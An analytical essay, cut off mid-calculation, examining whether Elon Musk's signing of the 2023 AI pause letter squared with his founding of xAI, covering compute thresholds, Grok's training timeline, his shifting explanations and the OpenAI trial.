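# Elon Musk's signature on the 2023 AI pause letter and the building of xAI

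## What the pause letter asked for, and Musk's place in AI before it

In March 2023 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. The two acts appear to conflict, and whether they do depends largely on exactly what he signed.

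### The letter's terms

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about a week before 22 March, the date on the institute's letter. The letter became public a week later. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first signatures on 29 March, and by 5 May the institute had counted 27,565. Musk is listed fourth among the prominent signatories, after three computer scientists, as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter".

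The pause letter asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

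Kahn noticed that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, a report of 31 March, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whose research the letter cited, also complained that "power" was undefined. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, thought a pause was a terrible idea. He objected that no moratorium could work without government enforcement, which he also opposed.

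The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using training compute to set the threshold for a pause. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication). A pause could apply to every training run above some number of operations, but the institute did not specify that number.

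Work below the threshold could continue. The letter called on developers to keep making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand, and the Future of Life Institute confirmed that the pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. It estimated that the request affected only "a very small pool of actors". A company with no model close to GPT-4, such as the one Musk had just incorporated, therefore had nothing to halt. It could hire staff, order hardware and train smaller models throughout the six months without breaking the letter's terms.

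### The letter's purpose

xAI looks worse when judged by the purpose of the pause. The letter described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and presented the pause as a step back from it. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to jointly write safety rules for the design and development of advanced AI, with independent experts auditing developers' compliance. A system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

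During the pause, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm, certification, and the tracking of large stocks of computing hardware. The letter also quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the compute used for new models, and said that point had come.

The Future of Life Institute believed that the leading developers would like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, and that this pressure would ease if they all publicly committed to pausing. By this reasoning, a rich new entrant would do some harm even if it trained nothing for six months, because the other developers would know it was coming and have one more reason not to wait.

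One reply is that the institute also thought six months was too short for others to catch up. It was answering a worry about foreign countries, but the reasoning seems to apply to a start-up too. A newcomer could also help to write the shared rules, perhaps more willingly than a company with products to protect. The drafters did not discuss newcomers, so the letter's purpose does not settle whether Musk should have founded xAI. It does provide a standard for judging what xAI did afterwards: whether it worked towards common rules, whether it let outsiders check its models, and whether it made the race faster.

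### Why buying chips is not yet training

A new developer usually needs a year or more to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time. The developer first orders specialised chips, mostly graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, and may wait months for them. The chips need a building with enough electricity, cooling and fast cabling for thousands of them to work as one machine. Meanwhile, the company recruits researchers, who are scarce and sought by rivals, and collects and cleans a huge body of text and computer code. The researchers try out designs on small models before starting the main training run, which lasts weeks or months. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, tests it and releases it.

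The arithmetic of the main run is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training on them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with none if the chips stay in their crates.

This is why a company could buy chips during the proposed pause and stay within the letter's terms. The purchase still matters because hardware is among the slowest and most expensive things to obtain, and a company that already has it can start a large training run on the day a pause ends. The drafters seem to have recognized this, since they wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability", but they did not ask companies to stop buying chips.

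### Musk and the Future of Life Institute

MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three colleagues founded the institute in 2014 as a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Musk was one of its first large backers. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), posted on the institute's site in January 2015, announced his gift for research on keeping AI beneficial. VICE World News reported a further $4 million from him in 2021, which brought his total to at least $14 million. It also found him on the institute's list of external advisers in January 2023, two months before the institute published the letter.

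Musk's funding of the Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence than it looks for the early suspicion that he was using the letter against OpenAI. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. According to VICE World News, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $25 million in 2021, and the institute's *Finances* page describes him as its largest donor by far. The institute now refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task), and it lists Musk's company as one of them.

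Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and he found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. The Future of Life Institute said that its own staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Both statements come from the institute, which had good reason to play down a famous donor's influence, but they agree with each other, and none of the critics whom Reuters and Kahn quoted offered evidence against them.

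If the institute's account is right, the letter's wording is evidence of what its drafters thought, while the evidence of Musk's views is his signature and whatever he said himself. The institute conceded that not all signatories agreed completely with the letter.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Musk had also put money into building AI, even as he warned publicly from 2014 on that people might lose control of it. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the laboratory Google now owns (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory, and Kahn described him as its biggest initial donor.

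Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The public reason at the time was Tesla's development of AI for self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) quoted OpenAI's notice that his departure would remove "a potential future conflict" as Tesla's work in AI grew.

Years later, OpenAI published a different account. It said that in late 2017 Musk and the other leaders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding while they argued, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. The others refused Musk's terms, arguing that no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. Musk then proposed merging it into Tesla. When he left, he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.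 According to an OpenAI timeline, he told its leaders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI released this material while Musk was suing it, and it chose which emails to show, so some caution is in order. But the two explanations are compatible, since planning to build advanced AI at Tesla would give Musk a conflict of interest on OpenAI's board. If the later account is even roughly accurate, Musk had wanted to run a rival laboratory for about five years when he signed the letter. That counts against the idea that xAI was only an answer to the letter's failure. It is equally consistent with Musk having wanted control all along and with his having long distrusted the people in charge of AI and thought he would be more careful.

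xAI was the first AI laboratory that he set up alone, and it has changed name and owner several times. Musk incorporated it as X.AI Corp. In March 2025 he combined it with X Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026 and sold its own shares to the public in June. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, and in October Musk agreed to change that to SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. The original short name, xAI, serves for all of these.

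### Statements, conduct and explanations

In weighing a public call for restraint, it helps to identify any conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop or slow down if a stated condition is met, such as rivals doing the same. For example, a man may tell his neighbours that he will give up his leaf blower if everyone else on the street gives up theirs. If they keep using theirs, he can keep using his without breaking his word, though it is fair to ask how hard he tried to persuade them.

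If a speaker gives up nothing by making a statement, whether or not he means it, the statement is weak evidence of what he will do. Someone who owns no car, for example, can call for a higher fuel tax without having to pay it. He may be sincere, but his support would be tested if he bought a car.

The letter's drafters wanted a pause that included all key actors, which sounds like a joint undertaking, but they wrote a request to laboratories and did not have the signatories promise anything. Reading Musk's signature as a conditional commitment ("I will hold back if the others do") therefore adds something to the text. Signing also required almost no sacrifice from Musk in March 2023, because xAI had no model to pause, though it did expose him to a charge of hypocrisy later.

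The questions for each episode from 2023 to 2026 are therefore what Musk said, what his company did in the same period, and which explanations fit both. The last is the hardest to answer because sincere fear, commercial self-interest and competitive pressure can each lead someone to call for a pause and also buy chips, and more than one may apply at once.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what else Musk and xAI would do. If Musk feared the technology and built it only because others would not stop, xAI should have taken safety measures that barely set it back against its rivals, and he should have slowed down when they offered to do the same. If he mainly wanted to hold competitors back, his calls for caution should have been loudest when xAI was behind, and should have required little of xAI itself. If competitive pressure drove his decisions, xAI's safety work should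 have shrunk whenever a rival pulled ahead, whatever he privately believed.

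## The founding of xAI during the proposed pause, March to November 2023

Musk's company was already incorporated when the pause letter appeared, and it had probably trained its first language model before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Some of the evidence for the steps in between comes from a state filing or public statements by Musk or xAI, but much of the rest comes from newspaper reports citing anonymous sources.

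| Date in 2023 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February to early March | Musk recruits AI researchers, including two from DeepMind | Press reports; xAI later listed both of them among its founders |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. | Nevada state filing |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, which reaches the news on 28 and 29 March | The published letter |
| By 12 April | Musk has bought about 10,000 graphics processors | Unnamed sources, in Business Insider |
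| 14 April | Musk is discussing funding with investors in SpaceX and Tesla | Unnamed sources, in the Financial Times |
| By 18 April | Musk says he will launch a rival to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot | Musk, in a television interview |
| 12 July | xAI launches publicly and names its team | xAI's website |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the date on the letter | The calendar |
| 3 November | xAI announces Grok | xAI's announcement |

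### What the public did not know in March

The filing is the most solid record from before the summer. It lists Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, as secretary, with 100 million shares authorised for sale, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The company had $100,000 of capital. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk to develop artificial intelligence, founds new corporation X.AI* reported that the document listed no other employees, included no plans, and mentioned AI only in the company's name.

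Musk was preparing to build AI before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March and before the pause letter was published, so xAI cannot have begun as a response to the letter's failure. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on his AI plans in late February. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* put the hiring of two former DeepMind researchers more than a month before the April reports, which means early March at the latest. *Elon Musk Sets Up AI Project for Twitter* (Orosa, 2023) named them as Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss.

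The filing surfaced on Friday 14 April, more than two weeks after the letter reached the news, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023). Until then, the public knew Musk as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, which is how the letter described him. Other signatories openly ran AI companies. Fortune (2023) listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the first signatories. When Tegmark laughed off the idea at the end of March that Musk wanted to slow down the competition, the public did not yet know that Musk had registered a competing company.

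In Musk's defence, X.AI then had little more than a name to disclose, and anyone who had read The Information knew that he was interested. He also confirmed the plan within days of the filing appearing. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported his announcement, which he made in an interview recorded on 13 April. Still, readers deciding how much weight to give his signature would have wanted to know about the company, and he was the person best placed to tell them.

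### The chips

On 12 April, Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) relayed Business Insider's report that Musk had recently bought 10,000 graphics processors for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk Buys Tens of Thousands of GPUs for Twitter AI Project* said that the project involved a large language model and was still in its initial phase, and that its possible uses included better search and targeted advertising. On 14 April, Financial Times sources quoted by PYMNTS gave a different purpose, saying that Musk had secured thousands of Nvidia processors "for the new project", meaning a start-up intended to rival OpenAI.

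Nobody has shown whether these were the same chips. The two projects seem to have been at least closely connected, since Orosa described Babuschkin and Kroiss as recruits to the Twitter effort and both were named among xAI's founders in July. On its website, xAI described itself as a separate company from X Corp., Twitter's parent, but said it would work closely with Twitter and Tesla. Musk controlled both Twitter and xAI, so processors bought for one could easily have been used by the other.

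The date of the order is also unknown. PC Gamer's *Calling for a pause on AI experimentation then spending millions on GPUs* put the letter before the purchase in its title, but the reports said only that Musk had bought the chips "recently". He may have ordered them before he signed or during the following two weeks. Neither would have broken the letter's terms, which did not cover hardware. An earlier order would make the missing disclosure more serious, because Musk would then have had a chip purchase to disclose as well as a shell company.

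PC Gamer could not establish the model either, and guessed at Nvidia's H100, then its newest chip for AI, or the older A100. This matters for whether xAI could have crossed the letter's threshold. A well-run H100 can deliver roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. From xAI's launch on 12 July to 22 September is 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds, so 10,000 of them running throughout would have completed:

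10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 6.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is slightly above the usual estimate for GPT-4. If Musk's 10,000 chips were H100s and were all installed by July, xAI had enough hardware to break the letter's terms within the six months, but whether it did depends on what it trained.

### Did any training run cross the threshold?

Nick Heer, a technology blogger, argued in Pixel Envy's *Grok* that the new model did not breach the letter "if you want to be pedantic". The letter had asked for a six-month pause and seven months had passed, and xAI itself placed Grok's abilities somewhere between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

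The first reason doesn't work because the letter asked laboratories to stop training, and a model announced in November must have been in training for some of the preceding months. The letter also asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so 22 September is only the earliest date on which it could have ended. The relevant facts are when xAI trained its models and how large they were.

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) is the main source for the dates, and it is a little loose. After going public in July the company trained a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It then produced Grok-1, the model behind the first public version of the chatbot. xAI said that it had developed Grok-1 over four months and called the product "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Counting back from 3 November, those two months began in early September.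 Grok-0's training therefore probably fell entirely within the six months, and so did roughly the first three weeks of Grok-1's.

The argument therefore depends entirely on Heer's second reason, that Grok was weaker than GPT-4. Training compute, the Future of Life Institute's proposed measure, is one way to check this, and test scores are another.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind published models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in its table *Compute-intensive models*. OpenAI has not released the true figure, and Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The table's notes give about 2.9 × 10²⁴ for Grok-1:

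2.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵ ≈ 0.14

By these numbers, Grok-1 used about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. Even if GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch's interval, Grok-1 used about a third as much.

Grok-0 was much smaller. xAI said that it used half the training resources of LLaMA 2 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained that model on about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch also uses, allows six operations per parameter for each token:

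6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Half of this is about 4 × 10²³. If "training resources" means compute, Grok-0 needed around a fiftieth of what Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

xAI's announcement said that models such as GPT-4 had significantly more data and compute behind them than Grok-1 did, and that xAI's next jump in capabilities would require tens of thousands of chips. In describing its engineering, the company also wrote of synchronising work across "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end", but this is probably a general description of how large training runs work. Twenty thousand H100s running for two months would have exceeded GPT-4's estimated compute, whereas Epoch's figure for Grok-1 is equivalent to only about 1,400 H100s over the same period.

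A later search by Epoch AI supports this reading. Epoch checked the releases of xAI and other developers with large stocks of hardware for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The earliest xAI model among the 33 it identified was Grok-2, released in August 2024.

The test scores that xAI published lead to the same answer:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
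|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school maths word problems) | 57.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 70.0% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs in Python) | 48.1% | 39.7% | 63.2% | 67% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 23.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian school-leaving maths exam, May 2023 | 41% | 37% | 59% | 68% |

GPT-4 outscored Grok-1 on every test, narrowly in programming and by a wide margin on the school word problems. Grok-0 scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on all of them.

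These are xAI's own results, and Fortune (2023) could not tell whether anyone independent had verified them. xAI also conceded that the first four tests are available on the web and might have been in its training data. It therefore added the Hungarian exam, which came out after it had collected the data, and graded the answers by hand. xAI was launching a product and had an incentive to make Grok look strong. If the results erred in its favour, the true gap to GPT-4 was larger, which strengthens the case that Grok-1 stayed below the threshold.

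Nothing suggests that xAI trained a stronger model and withheld it, though it could have. A new company trying to win users from OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back its best model.

Heer was right about the letter's terms, although only his second reason holds up. xAI did train models during the six months, but none that is known came close to GPT-4's compute. I would not take this as a sign of restraint. Nothing indicates that xAI limited a training run because of the letter, and the company was already preparing a much larger run when it announced Grok.

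### Hoffman's criticism

Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had covered OpenAI's salaries during its dispute with Musk, made the best-known objection on the day xAI launched. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) quoted him as looking "a little bit askance at signing a six month pause" while trying to accelerate one's own effort. Hoffman was hardly neutral, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and had co-founded Inflection AI, a language-model start-up that xAI was about to compete with. In the same interview, he praised Musk as one of the great entrepreneurs of the time.

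The best defence of Musk is that preparing to train a model is different from training one. A laboratory that fully observed the pause would probably have spent the six months much as xAI did, hiring, buying hardware and working on smaller models. On this view, Musk was not breaking the limit he asked others to accept.

This answer is correct under the letter's terms, with a small amendment from July onwards, when xAI had moved from preparing to training, though well below the threshold. It is a weaker answer to Hoffman, who accused Musk of wanting others to slow down while he sped up, not of training a forbidden model. The letter's threshold made that uneven slowdown possible, because OpenAI would have had to stop its most important work and xAI would have lost nothing.

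A pause would have helped Musk, though less than the harshest critics assumed. The Future of Life Institute had argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and xAI's results fit that claim fairly well. Nearly eight months after the Nevada filing, its best model still trailed GPT-4 on every test xAI published. But the company had gone from nothing to a model slightly better than GPT-3.5, and a pause at OpenAI would have let it close more of the gap.

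### The letter's purpose

The Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" was a pause in which the racing companies would coordinate on how to proceed more safely. xAI could have contributed to that without a frontier model. Its most visible step toward doing so was appointing Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had released a warning about AI that spring, signed by the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind among others. Choosing him suggests that Musk wanted advice from someone who took the dangers seriously. However, appointing an adviser fell well short of the independent auditing that the letter had called for.

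In the Grok announcement, xAI also planned to use AI tools to help people check a model's answers, to work on formal proofs that computer code is correct, and to make models harder to trick. It promised to work towards safeguards against catastrophic misuse. These are sensible aims, but they were plans for xAI's own safety research. The company did not mention shared rules with other laboratories or an outside review of Grok before its release, and it offered the prototype to a limited number of users in the United States.

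Heer thought it "idiotic" for someone who shared the letter's worries to launch a chatbot advertised as "spicy" and "rebellious". I think the jokes are the weaker part of the case, because a chatbot's tone has little to do with whether anyone can control a much more powerful system. The lack of coordination is more serious, because coordination was the purpose of the pause.

Meanwhile xAI had become a credible competitor. Metz and McBride reported that its website listed twelve men, including Musk, and that most of the team had worked at Google or DeepMind. The team included Christian Szegedy, a longtime research scientist at Google, and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote a 2014 paper on "Adam", a widely used method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. When Grok-1 appeared, a forum post titled *xAI announces Grok, beats GPT-3.5* cited the speed of the work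 as a sign that xAI might become a major player.

xAI cannot fairly be blamed for the failure of the pause. The leading laboratories had shown no sign of stopping in the two weeks before xAI's existence became public, and they were far ahead of it all year. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that technology executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter alone to stop them. By July, Musk was joining a race that was going ahead anyway, and another developer with a model near the level of GPT-3.5 probably changed the pace very little. But he had started recruiting for xAI before he signed the letter, and by November the company was preparing for training runs on tens of thousands of chips.

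## Musk's explanations for signing and then building

Musk has explained several times why he signed the pause letter and why he built xAI anyway. His reasons were mostly consistent until the summer of 2026, when he suggested that people should perhaps not stop AI even if they could.

### Why he signed

Musk spoke at the VivaTech technology conference in France on 16 June 2023, three months after incorporating xAI and less than four weeks before launching it. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He said he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. In a post on X on 5 November, two days after xAI announced Grok, he called signing "futile" and again said that it had put him on record.

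Both remarks came after the laboratories had ignored the letter, so they could be hindsight. But plenty of people did foresee the failure. That same March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that the drafters meant to start a conversation, Mollman reported. Even Tegmark told The Guardian that he had expected no more than that. Musk's low expectations therefore don't show that his signature was insincere, unless Tegmark's was too.

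Musk gave a third explanation under oath in September 2025, in a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he signed because "it seemed like a good idea", not because he had just incorporated a competitor. *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’*, in The Indian Express, quoted him as wanting "to urge caution with AI development". This sounds more hopeful than "futile", though he could have urged caution without expecting a pause.

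At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. The company's Nevada filing is dated 9 March 2023, so it was about two weeks old when the letter was written. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage, instead puts the signing shortly before the incorporation.

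Musk's answer is a poor reason for keeping quiet about xAI, because a non-binding letter can only work by persuading people. The answer may still explain why he had no legal duty to disclose the company.

### Why he built

Musk first gave a public reason for building advanced AI in July 2023, in a live audio talk on Twitter to launch xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build an AI of its own. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to make it "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", which he presented as the safer design.

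Three years later he told The Economist much the same, with less regret about the pause. "But even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said, according to a partial transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He had long declined to take part in AI, he said, or had created OpenAI only as a counterweight to Google. But OpenAI, and then Anthropic, which grew out of it, had sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention". Since everything seemed to lead to faster AI, he could be sad about it "or join the club". (The transcript wrongly assigns this passage to the interviewer.)

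His claim to have stayed out for so long is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which he sought control of the laboratory in 2017 and then wanted to merge it into Tesla. Robertson (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, described an email from Musk to Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to provide one through Tesla. By that account, he had entered AI development years before xAI.

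The larger change in Musk's statements was about whether a pause would be good at all. In 2023, he said that he would stop advanced AI if he could. In the 2026 interview, he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He no longer seemed sure that he would want to stop AI even if he could. He may have changed his mind, but a reason he adopted later cannot explain what he did in 2023.

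In August 2026, Musk gave a new reason at his first meeting with the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. The Information reported that he told them AI models would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX's AI division had to build the technology before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if humans will lose control regardless, it should not matter who builds the system first.

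Musk could answer that it still matters who builds the system. People may shape a system's aims before they lose control of it, as parents do with children, and he may think that xAI would instil better aims than its rivals. That would fit his talk of a truth-seeking AI in July 2023. But Landymore found no coherent argument, in the reported remarks, that xAI was safer than anyone else.

Musk also showed a simpler motive at the meeting. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relayed The Information's account, based on five anonymous insiders. Musk reportedly told staff that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant in their fields while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing.

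The August reason also fits poorly with Musk's April testimony, reported by Robertson, that xAI would probably not be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. A company can aim to be first and expect to fail, but by November SpaceX was renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Musk reportedly renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The rent might pay for xAI's later models, but in the meantime the chips help the companies that Musk said he had to beat.

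### Twelve years of warnings

Musk was warning about AI long before he had his own AI laboratory to promote. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014. He compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon, and said it never works out. In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk" to civilisation and called for regulation. That summer, as Pastis recalled, he also wrote that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea" and that competition between countries over it was the most likely cause of a third world war.

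At VivaTech in 2023, Musk spoke of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" from AI but thought a good one more likely. He later put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In April 2026 he said in court that he had "extreme concerns" and expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

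Musk's tone was very different in the Economist interview three months later. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked twice about the 10 to 20 per cent risk. He replied first that it was "not zero", and then that the universe would end in a cold grey soup anyway. When she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, he said, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it."

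Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a sympathetic summary of the interview, concluded that Musk stood by his earlier fear. That seems right, though incomplete. He also proposed that rival laboratories inspect each other's models, which would be pointless if he saw no danger.

Still, Musk had changed his mind about something more basic than the odds, which was whether losing control of AI would be a disaster. In the 2014 story, losing control of the demon is the disaster. By 2026 he thought that humans would probably lose control of AI and that "amazing abundance" would probably follow. Those forecasts are compatible only if an AI that nobody controls is likely to treat people well, and he said little in the interview to explain why it would.

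The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that Musk's decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had sold shares to the public the month before. His alarm in April had also served his interests, because he was asking a jury to punish OpenAI for abandoning a mission to protect humanity. His warnings in 2014 and 2017 are better evidence of what he believed, because he gave them years before he sued OpenAI or sold shares in an AI company to the public.

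### What he said in court, and what others made of it

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying the non-profit mission to which he had given $38 million. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and he testified for more than seven hours over three days.

Musk testified that he founded OpenAI because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, and because he wanted to create the opposite of Google, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*.

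Musk said much less about his reasons for building xAI. The closest he came to giving one was a remark in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*: "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe". Asked why xAI was not a charity, he said that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. Pastis reported that in May 2023, two months after incorporating xAI, Musk had told CNBC that he disagreed with companies profiting from AI.

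Musk also played down xAI's rivalry with OpenAI, saying xAI was only "technically" a competitor and had a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*.

During cross-examination, Savitt did not dispute that AI was dangerous but suggested that Musk worried about it most when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also argued that the lawsuit was meant to slow its growth and help xAI, AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution* (2026) reported. Altman later testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman recalled Musk saying that "people needed to know he was in charge".

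Altman and Brockman were defendants, with their company's future at stake. Savitt's suggestion fits much of the history, including Musk's departure from OpenAI, the letter and the lawsuit. But it doesn't settle his motive, because Musk would worry most when others had power whether he wanted it for its own sake or honestly thought himself the safest person to hold it.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, tried to keep the dangers of AI out of the case. When Musk brought up the end of humanity again while testifying, she stopped him with "They got it. It's enough", according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026). Outside the jury's hearing, she told his lawyers it was "ironic" that their client was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) also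 reported that she suspected plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She made these remarks while deciding what the jury could hear, and they were not findings about his motives.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict ended a claim for $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury therefore never had to decide who was telling the truth about motives either.

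### "It will be built anyway"

The argument that runs through Musk's explanations is a common one in AI, and he has never set it out in full. It seems to have four premises:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI soon, whatever Musk does.
2. If he stayed out, he would not delay them noticeably.
3. If he joins in, the result may be safer, because his AI would be better designed or because he could restrain the others.
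4. This benefit is greater than the harm from adding another competitor to the race.

It would follow that he should build one too.

The first premise looked sound in 2023 and looks sounder now. The second, that xAI would make no difference, is plausible because xAI started well behind, but Musk has reason to doubt it. He says that he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and accidentally sped up the whole field.

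Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, "I can make sure that they're safe", a statement of confidence that the founder of any laboratory could make. Musk distrusted Google and helped to found OpenAI, then distrusted OpenAI and founded xAI. If everyone who distrusts the existing laboratories starts another, the result is the race that the pause letter criticized. As Fortune noted, the letter also argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a group that includes Musk.

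Musk's own expert witness gave evidence against the fourth premise. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the letter, testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to AP.

A rough calculation shows how small that harm would have to be. Suppose that without xAI the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, the middle of Musk's range. Suppose also that xAI has a 10 per cent chance of building the system that matters most, and that in his hands the risk would fall to 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases a rival builds it, and the extra competition has raised the risk by some amount *x*, in percentage points:

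0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (15 + *x*) = 14.5 + 0.9*x*

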